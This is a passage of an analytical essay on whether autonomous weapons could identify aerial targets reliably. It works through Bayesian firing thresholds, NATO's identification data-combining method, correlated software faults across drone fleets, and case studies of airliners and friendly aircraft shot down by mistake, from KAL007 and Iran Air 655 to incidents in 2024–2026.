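The prior odds can also change during a war. In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Ralston (1999) points out that after several days of a successful air campaign nearly every unknown aircraft may be friendly. If nine of the ten hostile aircraft in the war case were gone, the final odds would fall to about 9.5 to 1, but a machine using the first day's figures would still calculate 95 to 1.

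### The odds needed to fire

How sure an attacker should be depends on how bad it is to shoot down the wrong aircraft compared with letting a hostile one go. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, W the cost of a wrong kill and M the cost of a missed hostile. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the less costly choice when

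p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the odds that the target is hostile. If a commander considers a wrong kill 100 times as bad as a missed hostile, the odds must exceed 100 to 1. Even the first war case, at 95 to 1, falls just short. One more independent clue, even one only twice as common among hostile aircraft as among others, would raise the odds to 190 to 1, which is enough. The formula compares firing with holding fire and leaves out the option of taking another look.

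Ralston applies the same reasoning to an imaginary force with four sources of evidence: IFF, radar recognition, visual observation and a data network. He chose the error rates and penalties arbitrarily. When 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, the rule with the lowest penalty labels only 13 percent of the hostile aircraft and 0.06 percent of the friendly ones "hostile". Most of the hostile aircraft are labeled "unknown, assume enemy", which would not normally lead to an attack. When 99 percent are friendly, the best rule is never to fire, because firing would require a combined likelihood ratio of 891 and the set of readings that points most strongly to an enemy reaches only 270.

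Planners can also use his method to write rules of engagement. The four sources can produce 54 combinations of readings, which allow about 10 million billion rules on when to fire. Only 55 of those rules are worth considering. Planners can rank the combinations by likelihood ratio and permit fire on every one above a chosen threshold. A verbal rule like the one for F-15C crews in 1991, which required several separate checks, may forbid a shot even when other evidence is overwhelming. But crews can remember a verbal rule and tell when someone has broken it.

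Commanders already vary the threshold without calculating it. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how Navy fighters protecting an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show it is friendly or harmless, because one attacker that gets through could disable the carrier. If a wrong kill were only four times as bad as letting that attacker through, silence alone would justify firing in the war case. Over NATO territory in the Cold War, an intruder that passed one layer of defences would have met another, so pilots were to assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly.

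Tank crews are more like the carrier's defenders, because the tank that shoots first has a large advantage and a crew that hesitates may die. An uncrewed fighter has no crew to lose, so failing to shoot a hostile does less harm when the fighter is not protecting anything valuable. In that case, it should need stronger evidence before firing than a crewed fighter or a tank. This supports using a stricter threshold for uncrewed aircraft in both domains.

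People also change their thresholds for worse reasons. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, air defence gunners in training exercises were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. A recent attack is some evidence that more enemies are nearby, but gunners probably give it too much weight. A machine's threshold would not shift in this way, but it also would not adjust to a real change in the odds that an aircraft is hostile unless someone had programmed it to.

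Giving every wrong kill the same penalty is too crude when airliners are nearby. Suppose a track is 99 percent likely to be hostile, 0.9 percent likely to be a friendly fighter and 0.1 percent likely to be an airliner. The penalty is 1 for missing a hostile, 50 for shooting down a friendly fighter and 5,000 for shooting down an airliner. Holding fire then has an expected penalty of 0.99. Firing has an expected penalty of 5.45, of which 5 comes from the small chance of killing a few hundred passengers.

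Sensor tests cannot determine these costs. Ralston expects commanders to set them largely by judgement, considering the political as well as the military effects of friendly fire. A shot that passes the threshold can still be unlawful, because the duty of precaution would forbid firing even at odds of 1,000 to 1 if the crew had skipped a feasible check.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding sensors should make identification more reliable. Ralston assumed that the errors of his sources were independent, and he set the identification rule to detect half of the hostile aircraft. When he added three more mediocre sources to his original four, the share of friendly aircraft labelled hostile fell from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

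A data network can easily break this assumption. Suppose one fighter gets no IFF reply and reports the track as a probable enemy. A second fighter also gets no reply, and its software treats the report as separate evidence and multiplies the two results. In the war case, the software calculates odds of 250 to 1, enough to fire under the 100-to-1 rule. If a broken transponder caused both silences, the true odds are still 5 to 1.

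Sensors that work differently can also fail together. Jamming may drown out an aircraft's reply and add noise to its radar profile, which makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose that under jamming the classifier wrongly flags half of the silent friendly and civil aircraft as hostile, while still flagging 95 percent of the hostile ones. The final probability falls from 90 percent to 49 percent, the same as in the crisis.

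### NATO's method for combining evidence

NATO has a standard procedure for this calculation, the Identification Data Combining Process. *STANAG 4162* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, included a chapter on handling sources that depend on one another. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) gives the clearest public account of the steps. Bodenmüller works for Airbus, which builds such systems.

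The software first matches each report to a track. It then looks up how often each kind of object would produce that report, using a table that engineers filled in beforehand. A second table converts the result into a common set of classes, typically own, enemy and non-aligned aircraft, each divided into military and civil. Engineers can prepare different values for conditions such as a jammed radar. In the jamming example, the software could use the 20 percent failure rate, provided that the jamming had been detected.

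Next, the software multiplies the likelihoods for each class and applies the prior odds, which NATO calls the force mix ratio, to get a probability for every class. A loss table scores how bad it would be to give each possible label, such as friend, suspect or hostile, to each class of aircraft. The software weights these scores by the probabilities and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. Separate loss tables apply in peacetime, in periods of tension, and when an aircraft enters a self-defence zone.

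The software also checks for contradictions, because multiplication can hide them. If one source makes it 50 times as likely that an aircraft is an enemy and another makes it 50 times less likely, the two cancel out, and the track looks as if there were no evidence about it. The software alerts an operator when this happens, but in a delegated engagement nobody would be there to respond. A programmer could tell the machine to hold fire whenever its sources disagree, but an enemy might then protect its aircraft by creating disagreements.

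Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, likewise describe the result as a recommendation to an operator. They helped to develop the standard and tested a prototype in a German air control centre. They wanted units to exchange the evidence from each source before anyone had interpreted it. Bodenmüller explains that this is needed because networks such as Link 16 pass on only the final label, so the receiving crew can't tell what evidence it is based on. Sharing that evidence would let the second fighter's crew see that they were about to count the same silence again.

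The public evidence on how well the method works is thin. Stroscher and Schneider reported that imprecise figures in the tables caused no problem when the sensors were familiar, but they gave no error rates. They also found that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that only intensive testing could get the settings right. Bodenmüller reported that the results met operators' expectations, but those expectations might have been wrong, and he published no figures for reasons of secrecy. Ralston thought reliable data on each sensor's performance would be the hardest part to get, since performance changes with distance, height and viewing angle.

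Evidential reasoning, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, is an alternative to Bayes' rule that can leave some of the belief based on each source uncommitted instead of dividing it all between friend and enemy. Peri, in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, describes a US Navy-funded test system that uses both methods, and work on evidential reasoning continues in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026). Evidential reasoning represents ignorance better than Bayes' rule, but its standard way of combining sources also assumes that they are independent.

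The same arithmetic applies to other targets, and Bodenmüller extends the NATO method to ships and ground vehicles. The evidence available on the ground is different, though. Ten enemy trucks among 100 civilian ones give the same prior odds as the war case, but civilian trucks don't answer coded questions. Used alone, the same classifier would raise the odds that a truck is an enemy to only 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66 percent. A drone crew with a good camera view might do much better.

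### One fault across a fleet

These probabilities describe one shot at a time. When many weapons run the same software, a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, as Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

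Suppose 50 fighters each meet one friendly aircraft a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of shooting it down. If the mistakes are independent, the force loses half an aircraft a day on average, and the chance of losing five or more in a day is about 1 in 7,000. Now suppose a single software fault causes all the mistakes, and the conditions that trigger it occur on one day in 100. The average loss is the same, but the force loses all 50 aircraft on that day and none on the other 99. Testing that never included those conditions would find no mistakes.

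Scharre gives a real example of a shared fault, though it didn't involve weapons. When eight F-22s crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, their onboard computers shut down and the aircraft were nearly lost. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

The contrast with human pilots is less sharp than the 50-fighter example suggests. Pilots share training, rules and controllers, and a wrong label on the data link can mislead all of them. Drones with identical software see a target from different angles, so they may not all misread it. Still, a second drone's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the war case, agreement between two independent classifiers would raise the odds to about 1,800 to 1, while agreement between two that always make the same mistakes would leave them at 95 to 1.

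Buying software from several companies would probably help, but less than it would if the programs' errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites a study of AI-written programs in which a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

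There is reason to expect radar classifiers from competing companies to share errors, because few measurements of enemy aircraft exist and the companies may have to train their software on the same ones, or on similar simulations. Findings of shared errors among language models may not apply to radar classifiers, though, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such findings depend partly on what one assumes independent models would do.

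Human approval limits the damage from a shared fault even when it doesn't prevent the first mistake. Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons that use the same faulty targeting software. A person who has to authorise each launch can stop after one bad result. A drone that chooses its own targets could keep firing until it ran out of missiles, and the longer it searched, the more wrong targets it would meet. Commanders could reduce this risk by limiting how many missiles each drone may fire and how many drones patrol at once, though this would make the drones less useful.

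One advantage of software is that engineers can correct every copy after a mistake, whereas an air force has to retrain its pilots one by one. The engineers would first have to find the fault, though, and a drone patrolling with its data link off would not receive the correction until it landed.

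## Civilians in the airspace and airliners shot down by mistake

Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, so a fighter pilot who sees an unknown track over the front can be almost certain that it isn't an airliner. The premise that few civilians are present in air combat is about as true there as it could be, but in other recent wars air forces have fought beside open air routes.

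### Fighting next to airliners

On 7 May 2025 India struck sites in Pakistan, and the two air forces fought a long-range battle that, by Pakistani accounts, involved more than 100 aircraft. Crews on both sides reportedly stayed in their own airspace and fired across the border. Pakistan had not closed its airspace, and its military said 57 commercial flights were using it when the attack began. If those flights had been spread evenly over the country, a fighter radar searching 120 degrees out to 150 kilometres would have covered one or two. Because airliners follow airways, the number would have varied from none to several, depending on the fighter's position.

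Over the next few days, Indian officers in turn accused Pakistan of keeping its airspace open while sending drones across the border, so that airliners would act as a shield. They showed a flight-tracking picture of an airliner on its way to Lahore and said India's air defences had held back because of the civil traffic. Pakistan rejected the accusation. Neither side hit an airliner, which is some evidence that modern forces can fight near civil traffic without disaster, but the fighting lasted only four days.

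Governments can reduce the danger by closing airspace when they expect an attack. During the 2026 crisis in the Gulf and the wider Middle East, more than ten states closed theirs partly or fully, according to Juan Carlos Salazar, who heads ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency. Closures push the airliners that still fly onto fewer routes, which become busier. They also depend on the government that controls the airspace, which may not be the attacker and may know little about the attacker's plans.

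ICAO warned in a statement of 2 September 2026 that civil aircraft faced a growing risk of being targeted or caught in crossfire. It listed long-range weapons, drones, advanced air defences and interference with satellite navigation among the causes, and said that rerouting flights doesn't remove the underlying threat. It also asked military and civil authorities to coordinate better so that forces don't mistake airliners for military targets. The statement contains no figures, so it is better evidence of official concern than of the size of the risk.

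Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, had given a more specific warning in January 2025. Reuters' *Europe’s aviation regulator issues new warning for Russian airspace* quotes its advice to avoid Russian airspace west of 60 degrees east, roughly the line of the Urals, at every altitude. EASA cited poor coordination between civil and military authorities and possible misidentification. Russian air defences shoot at drones in a large area of open airspace next to Ukraine's closed airspace, while airliners land and take off there.

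The sky holds far fewer people than the ground. About a million people are in the air at any moment, which averages one for every 500 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, while land averages more than 50 people per square kilometre. An air-to-air warhead is dangerous only within tens of metres, and controllers usually keep airliners several kilometres apart. A missile that hits the right aircraft is therefore very unlikely to hurt anyone in another one.

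In most known cases of airliners being shot down, someone aimed at the airliner, believing it was something else or on a hostile mission, rather than hitting it while aiming at another aircraft. The low density of air traffic makes that mistake rarer but doesn't otherwise protect passengers. A planner considering a ground strike can often expect a few civilian deaths and try to reduce them. A long-range shot at an aircraft usually kills no civilians, but it has a small chance of killing several hundred.

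Light aircraft are a growing part of the problem, because fighters now hunt drones that are about as small and slow. *Fighter Nearly Fired on Light Plane, General Says* (Teige, 2026) reports an interview with Lithuania's chief of defence, General Raimundas Vaikšnoras, who said that a fighter had come close that spring to firing on an ultralight, an aircraft that carries only one or two people. Military and civil controllers have since revised their procedures for keeping other aircraft clear when they respond to a threat. An autonomous system that ruled out every target with a civil transponder signal might still fire on a light aircraft, because some have no transponder.

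### People underneath

Falling wreckage from air combat can hit civilians on the ground. A fighter weighs ten tonnes or more, and an AIM-120 missile weighs about 160 kilograms at launch. After the battle of May 2025, people in the Indian state of Punjab found large parts of a Chinese-made PL-15 air-to-air missile in a field. The danger is small over the ocean, but air forces often fight over inhabited land because they are defending it.

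A missile hit a house in the Polish village of Wyryki on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s were shooting at Russian drones. Officials at first attributed the damage to a drone. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita then reported that a missile from one of the defending fighters had caused it. The usual account became that a Polish F-16 had fired an AIM-120, the possibility raised in TWZ's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025), but that account was wrong about both the aircraft and the missile.

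A year later, prosecutors in Lublin concluded that the missile was an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a shorter-range, heat-seeking weapon, fired by a Dutch F-35 pilot (Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026)). The confusion lasted partly because the two types of fighter carry the same missiles. The warhead exploded when it hit the house and damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but nobody was hurt, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

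Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the missile missed its drone or broke down. The answer may be in the secret part of the prosecutors' reasoning. The news site Onet reported soon after the incident that a technical fault made the missile veer towards the ground almost as soon as it left the aircraft. But one of the possible faults Onet listed, losing the target's radar signature, makes little sense for a heat-seeking missile.

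The prosecutors found no crime and called the damage an unavoidable consequence of responding quickly. Poland's operational commander had ordered the shot to protect populated areas from the drones. General Roman Polko, a former commander of Polish special forces, told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles are badly suited to shooting at drones. He added that a drone left alone might have flown on and hit a block of flats in Lublin.

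A machine could estimate part of that trade-off. Suppose one missile in 20 fails and comes down with a live warhead. If buildings cover 1 percent of the ground below, about one shot in 2,000 will hit a building. If they cover 30 percent, as they might in a town, about one in 70 will. These figures are invented, but an air force has real failure rates and maps, and could forbid its drones to fire over towns. Specifying when a drone heading for Lublin justifies breaking that rule would be harder. The civilians at risk in this case were on the ground, so on this point an air-to-air shot over a town differs from a ground strike only in degree.

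### Six airliners

The six best-documented military shootdowns of airliners since 1970 killed 1,179 people. ICAO examined the attacks on the Libyan, Korean and Iranian airliners, while national authorities produced the main findings on the others. Some investigators depended on evidence from the side that fired. Iran investigated its own missile unit, for instance, and much of Russia's information about its air defences is not public.

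| Flight | Deaths | What the sensors showed | What the shooters believed | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan Arab 114, 1973 | 108 | A radar track, then an airliner in plain view | It might be on a hostile mission and was trying to escape | About 15 minutes | Israel's chief of staff |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | A radar track without a Soviet IFF reply; the pilot saw lights | It was an American reconnaissance aircraft | About two and a half hours | Soviet air defence generals |
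| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | A climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code | It was an Iranian F-14 descending to attack | About seven minutes from take-off | The ship's captain |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | 298 | Unpublished | It was probably a Ukrainian military aircraft | Unknown | A missile crew nobody has publicly identified |
| Ukraine International 752 (PS752), 2020 | 176 | A track in the wrong direction, from a misaligned launcher | It was a cruise missile | About 45 seconds | The launcher's operator |
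| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | 38 | Unpublished; Russia was tracking drones | Not established | Unknown | Not established |

Fighters shot down the Libyan and Korean airliners, the only two that had strayed off course. Missiles fired from a ship or the ground hit the other four, which were on scheduled flights in airspace that the authorities had left open to them. Closing that airspace in time would have saved those four, but it wouldn't have helped a crew who didn't know where they were.

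### Two lost airliners and the fighters that met them

The Israeli pilots who intercepted Libyan Arab 114 over Sinai knew it was an airliner. Its crew had got lost in bad weather on the flight to Cairo and crossed the Suez Canal into then Israeli-occupied territory. The fighters flew alongside, signalled to the crew to land and fired warning shots. The airliner descended towards an Israeli air base and then turned back west, which the Israelis took as an attempt to escape. The airliner's crew apparently thought they had overshot Cairo and that the fighters were Egyptian.

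General David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, authorised the pilots to fire. Israel said afterwards that it had feared a terrorist mission, and that the pilots had seen no passengers because the window blinds were down. Better recognition software would not have prevented the attack, since the pilots had recognised the aircraft correctly. A machine programmed never to attack an airliner would not have fired. But a government worried about a suicide attack would probably have wanted an exception to that rule, and somebody would then have had to decide whether it applied to this flight.

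Korean Air Lines 007 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul with its autopilot in the wrong mode, and drifted hundreds of kilometres off course. It crossed the Soviet peninsula of Kamchatka, where fighters failed to catch it, and then headed for the island of Sakhalin. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near Kamchatka earlier that night, and Soviet controllers assumed they were tracking it or another like it. The RC-135 is a relative of the Boeing 707 and cruises at about an airliner's speed, so the track alone was consistent with their assumption.

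In Soviet recordings that Russia handed over in the 1990s, General Valery Kamensky says they must find out whether the aircraft is civil. General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded the fighters on Sakhalin, replies that no civil aircraft would have flown over Kamchatka and come in from the ocean without identifying itself. The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows but had not told the controllers because they did not ask. He also fired warning bursts from his cannon, but without tracer rounds, which the airliner's crew would have been more likely to see at night.

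ICAO concluded in 1993 that the Soviet commanders had not made every effort to identify the aircraft before ordering it shot down. They had more than two hours to identify it, so slow human reactions were not the problem. The airliner was also sending a civil transponder signal, which a Japanese radar station picked up, but Soviet IFF equipment worked on different frequencies and could not have received it.

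Given the Soviet data, a machine's response would have depended almost entirely on its rules. If the rules had treated any intruder that sent no friendly reply as hostile, the machine would have fired, probably over Kamchatka if it had been able to catch the airliner there. It would have held fire if the rules had required positive evidence of a military aircraft, because the Soviets had only inferred that the aircraft was military from its route and silence. A machine would have applied the stricter rule without Kornukov's impatience. It might also have let a real RC-135 go, but that would have been a modest loss because a reconnaissance aircraft carries no bombs.

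### The Vincennes and a ship that held fire

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The civil airport at Bandar Abbas was also a military base where Iran kept F-14s. The flight left 27 minutes late, which made it harder for the ship's crew to match it to a timetable. It climbed normally along an established air route that passed almost over the ship.

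A sailor told the captain's team that the aircraft had given a military IFF reply associated with F-14s, but the ship's recordings contained only a civil code. US Navy investigators thought the sailor had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, so it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. The crew's radio warnings went unanswered. Most were on a military frequency the airliner could not receive, and the few on the civil emergency frequency did not identify the airliner in a way its pilots would easily have recognised.

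Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's computers showed it climbing, as Schmitt pointed out in his defence of machines. Captain Will Rogers had about four minutes from the first report of a possible F-14. He also knew that an Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors a year earlier on the USS Stark, whose crew had failed to defend it. He told his superiors that he meant to fire, they agreed, and the Vincennes launched two missiles.

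Of the six cases, this one best supports using machines. The computers had the correct height and transponder code, but people under stress misread their displays and believed one another's mistaken reports. A machine that held fire whenever it received a civil code from a climbing aircraft on an air route would not have shot down the airliner.

Rogers had reason to distrust the civil code, though, because American intelligence had warned that Iranian fighters might use one as a disguise. If the programmers had shared that worry, they might have set the machine to give more weight to other evidence, namely that the aircraft came from a base with F-14s, was heading straight for the ship during a battle, and ignored warnings. All of this was true, so a machine that classified the aircraft as hostile on that evidence would have fired without misreading any of its instruments.

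David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was following the same track with much the same information. He was calmer than the stressed team that fired, and he judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because his ship had detected no radar emissions from it and partly because F-14s were poorly equipped to attack ships. The event therefore does not show that people in general would have fired. Identical software on both ships would probably have reached the same decision, whether right or wrong.

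### Missiles from the ground

The missile that hit MH17 over eastern Ukraine came from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defence system. According to the international criminal investigation, the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade and had been brought across the border to support separatist forces. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet three days earlier, after one of its transport aircraft was shot down, and MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 airliners over the area on the day MH17 was hit.

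In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men for helping to bring the Buk launcher that shot down Flight MH17 to the field it fired from. The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, which is no excuse under Dutch law. Investigators have never named the people who fired or established what they saw. A complete Buk battery has a separate search radar and a command vehicle, but this launcher seems to have operated alone. Its own radar covered a narrow part of the sky, and its IFF could recognise friendly aircraft but not civil ones.

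With the same equipment as the crew that shot down MH17, a machine would have detected a large aircraft at high altitude, flying straight at about 900 kilometres per hour, with no friendly reply. If programmed to attack aircraft that gave no reply, it would have fired. If programmed to ignore anything flying steadily above 32,000 feet, it would have held fire, but a force worried about high-flying military transports might not have accepted that rule. Anyone with an internet connection could have seen MH17 on a flight-tracking website. The launcher's crew, or a machine in their place, needed that information far more than faster processing.

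Iran shot down PS752 on 8 January 2020, hours after it had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces. It expected retaliation but left Tehran's airport open. Iranian investigators found that soldiers had moved a Tor missile launcher and failed to realign it, so the bearings it showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The launcher's operator reported the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. He then fired without the permission that his orders required, and fired again about half a minute later.

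A machine free to choose targets would have had the same wrong alignment and computed the same false direction, and it might well have fired sooner. It could have detected that the target was climbing steadily, which would be odd for a cruise missile. Software that compared radar tracks with civil transponder reports might also have detected that every airliner in the area appeared in the wrong place, but the Tor's designers or users would have had to add that check.

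The operator who shot down PS752 broke the rules by firing without approval. A software lock on the launcher that prevented this would have saved the airliner, because approval never came. PS752 is therefore good evidence for using software to enforce human approval, but rather poor evidence for using software to replace it. The military had also cleared the flight for take-off, so somebody in the same chain of command knew that an airliner was about to leave.

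Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was trying to land at Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024. Three days later, Vladimir Putin said that Russian air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around Grozny at the time (Fortune, 2024). The flight recorders registered two external impacts less than half a minute apart (Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*). The crew tried to reach another airport but crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 29 survived.

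Kazakhstan's interim report attributed the damage to probable warhead fragments but did not establish their origin, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*. But two months earlier, in the Kremlin's *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025), Putin had said that Russia was tracking three drones and that two of its missiles burst perhaps ten metres from the airliner, possibly because they self-destructed. He blamed the presence of a drone and technical malfunctions in the air defence system.

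This account leaves open whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a drone and nearly hit the airliner. In April 2026 the two governments agreed on the phrase "unintended operation of an air defense system" in their *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The phrase could describe a human mistake, an equipment fault, or a launcher that fired when nobody meant it to. Nobody can say whether a machine would have done better until Russia or the investigators publish what the sensors showed and who gave the order. If the launcher acted on its own, the case would count against automation.

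### The disputed shots at Borris

Small drones have made it easier to suspect an aircraft that has nothing to do with a conflict. On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at what they believed were drones while a Widerøe Dash 8 was passing overhead on its way to Billund airport. The soldiers were guarding Ukrainians training there and had seen drones on several earlier nights, including one 30 metres up that was shining a light on a building (Grimnes (2026), in *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*).

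The Danish military at first said the shots were fired at 20:20, well after the airliner had gone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes evidence found by the broadcaster TV2 that contradicts this. Flight data showed the airliner over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07, and at 20:09 a resident sent a message saying that soldiers had just shot at a plane. He and his wife had seen flashing lights pass over shortly before they heard the shots.

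On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Major General Peter Boysen, accepted that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08, but denied that they had fired at the airliner. He said the soldiers were certain they had shot at drones and had aimed in an entirely different direction. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the army had worked out the correct time of the shooting before its first report, then changed it without explaining why.

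The army's correction makes a mistake more plausible but doesn't prove one. The witnesses saw an aircraft and heard shots, and could easily have connected the two wrongly. The soldiers know where they were aiming, but they have an obvious interest in the answer. The airliner was probably safe in either case, because the army says the ammunition could reach about 1,900 metres, and the published figures for the airliner's height are 2,100 and 2,800 metres.

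At night, a camera alone would have shown a machine the same moving lights that the soldiers saw. A cheap receiver for civil transponder signals would have let either the machine or the soldiers match one set of lights to a scheduled flight.

### Whether machines would have made fewer mistakes

People decided to fire in at least five of the six shootdowns, but the cases suggest that only some autonomous weapons would have made fewer mistakes. A weapon that attacked every aircraft without a friendly reply would probably have shot down the Korean, Iranian, Malaysian and Ukrainian airliners, and also the Libyan one, without the warning shots that preceded the actual attack. A weapon able to receive civil transponder signals would probably have spared all five if it held fire whenever it received one.

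These machines differ in the rule and the receiver, and an air force could give both to its human crews. A crew might break the rule under stress, as the operator in Tehran broke his. A machine would follow it, even when an enemy bomber imitated an airliner. Commanders who feared that would be tempted to loosen the rule, and would then face something like Rogers's decision, but months in advance.

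All six cases are failures, and nobody keeps a matching list of the times when people held fire. Carlson's decision not to fire is on record only because another ship fired. European air forces regularly send fighters to intercept airliners that have lost radio contact, and the pilots check the aircraft, signal to it and return to base. A fair comparison of people and machines would need the number of such encounters as well as the number of disasters for each, and no such figures exist for machines.

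The six shootdowns are also weak evidence about long-range air combat. The Israeli and Soviet pilots each flew close enough to see the airliner before firing. None of the roughly 70 long-range shots before 1991 in Higby's table is known to have hit an airliner, but that is a small sample. If each shot had carried a 4 percent risk of hitting one, there would still have been about a 1 in 17 chance that none of the 70 did. Many of the shots were also fired where there was little civil air traffic.

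In the four surface-launched cases, the people who fired had only instruments to go by, as they would in a long-range shot. But a ship or a launcher can't go and take a closer look. A fighter can, and an uncrewed one can do it without risking a pilot. An air force worried about airliners could require its drones to approach any doubtful track and photograph it before firing. In a war against capable fighters, it would lose some drones and most of the advantage of a long-range missile by doing this, but in a crisis, when nearly everything in the sky is civil or friendly, the requirement would often be worthwhile.

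A missile can also hit the wrong target even when its crew chose a legitimate one. In October 2001 a Russian airliner, Siberia Airlines 1812, crashed into the Black Sea during a Ukrainian air defence exercise, killing all 78 people on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents for most former Soviet states, concluded that an S-200 missile fired at a target drone had hit the airliner instead, more than 200 kilometres from the launch site. Ukraine paid compensation, though its courts later held that the cause was unproven. If the committee was right, the crew aimed at the drone, but the missile's guidance system followed the only large aircraft it could still detect.

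## Friendly aircraft shot down by mistake

A fighter is a lawful target by nature only if it belongs to the enemy. In many air campaigns, most of the military aircraft near a pilot are on the pilot's own side, so knowing that an aircraft is military does little to show whether it is a lawful target. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is usually not a war crime, and most of the victims are service members who accepted some danger. Still, these accidents are a more direct test than the airliner cases of the premise that aerial targets are clear, because they involve military aircraft, the kind the premise describes.

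### Two Black Hawks after a visual pass

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq under the control of an AWACS radar aircraft. They encountered two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard, according to a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

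The F-15 pilots checked for a friendly reply. The unencrypted check failed because the helicopter crews had left their transponders on the code for flights outside the zone. The lead pilot later said that the encrypted check had shown a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. The AWACS crew had labelled the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning, but nobody on board warned the fighters. The pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft would enter the zone until they had swept it.

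The pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot passed above and to one side at several hundred miles an hour and thought he saw Mi-24 Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

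The pilots had about eight minutes between the first radar contact and the shots, so they were not short of time. The Air Force's accident report, as GAO describes it, concentrated on problems of command and control. But the visual check also failed, which is a problem for the idea that an uncrewed jet should approach any doubtful track and photograph it. Software could analyze a sharp photograph for longer than a pilot can glance out of a cockpit, but its training images would still need to include Black Hawks with fuel tanks.

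### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. The incident happened early on 2 March local time, the third day of the war with Iran, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. "Air defences" can mean fighters as well as missile batteries, and CENTCOM did not say which it meant.

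The remaining details come from press reports. Three people familiar with initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft. TWZ could not confirm this, but considered it consistent with the damage to one F-15E and the survival of every crew (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible…*, 2026). People familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

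Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called the F/A-18 account uncorroborated in June. He was reporting on three Iranian pilots who, with their faces hidden, had told state television that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis. The pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit, though CENTCOM had also mentioned Iranian aircraft. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a finding on who fired or why.

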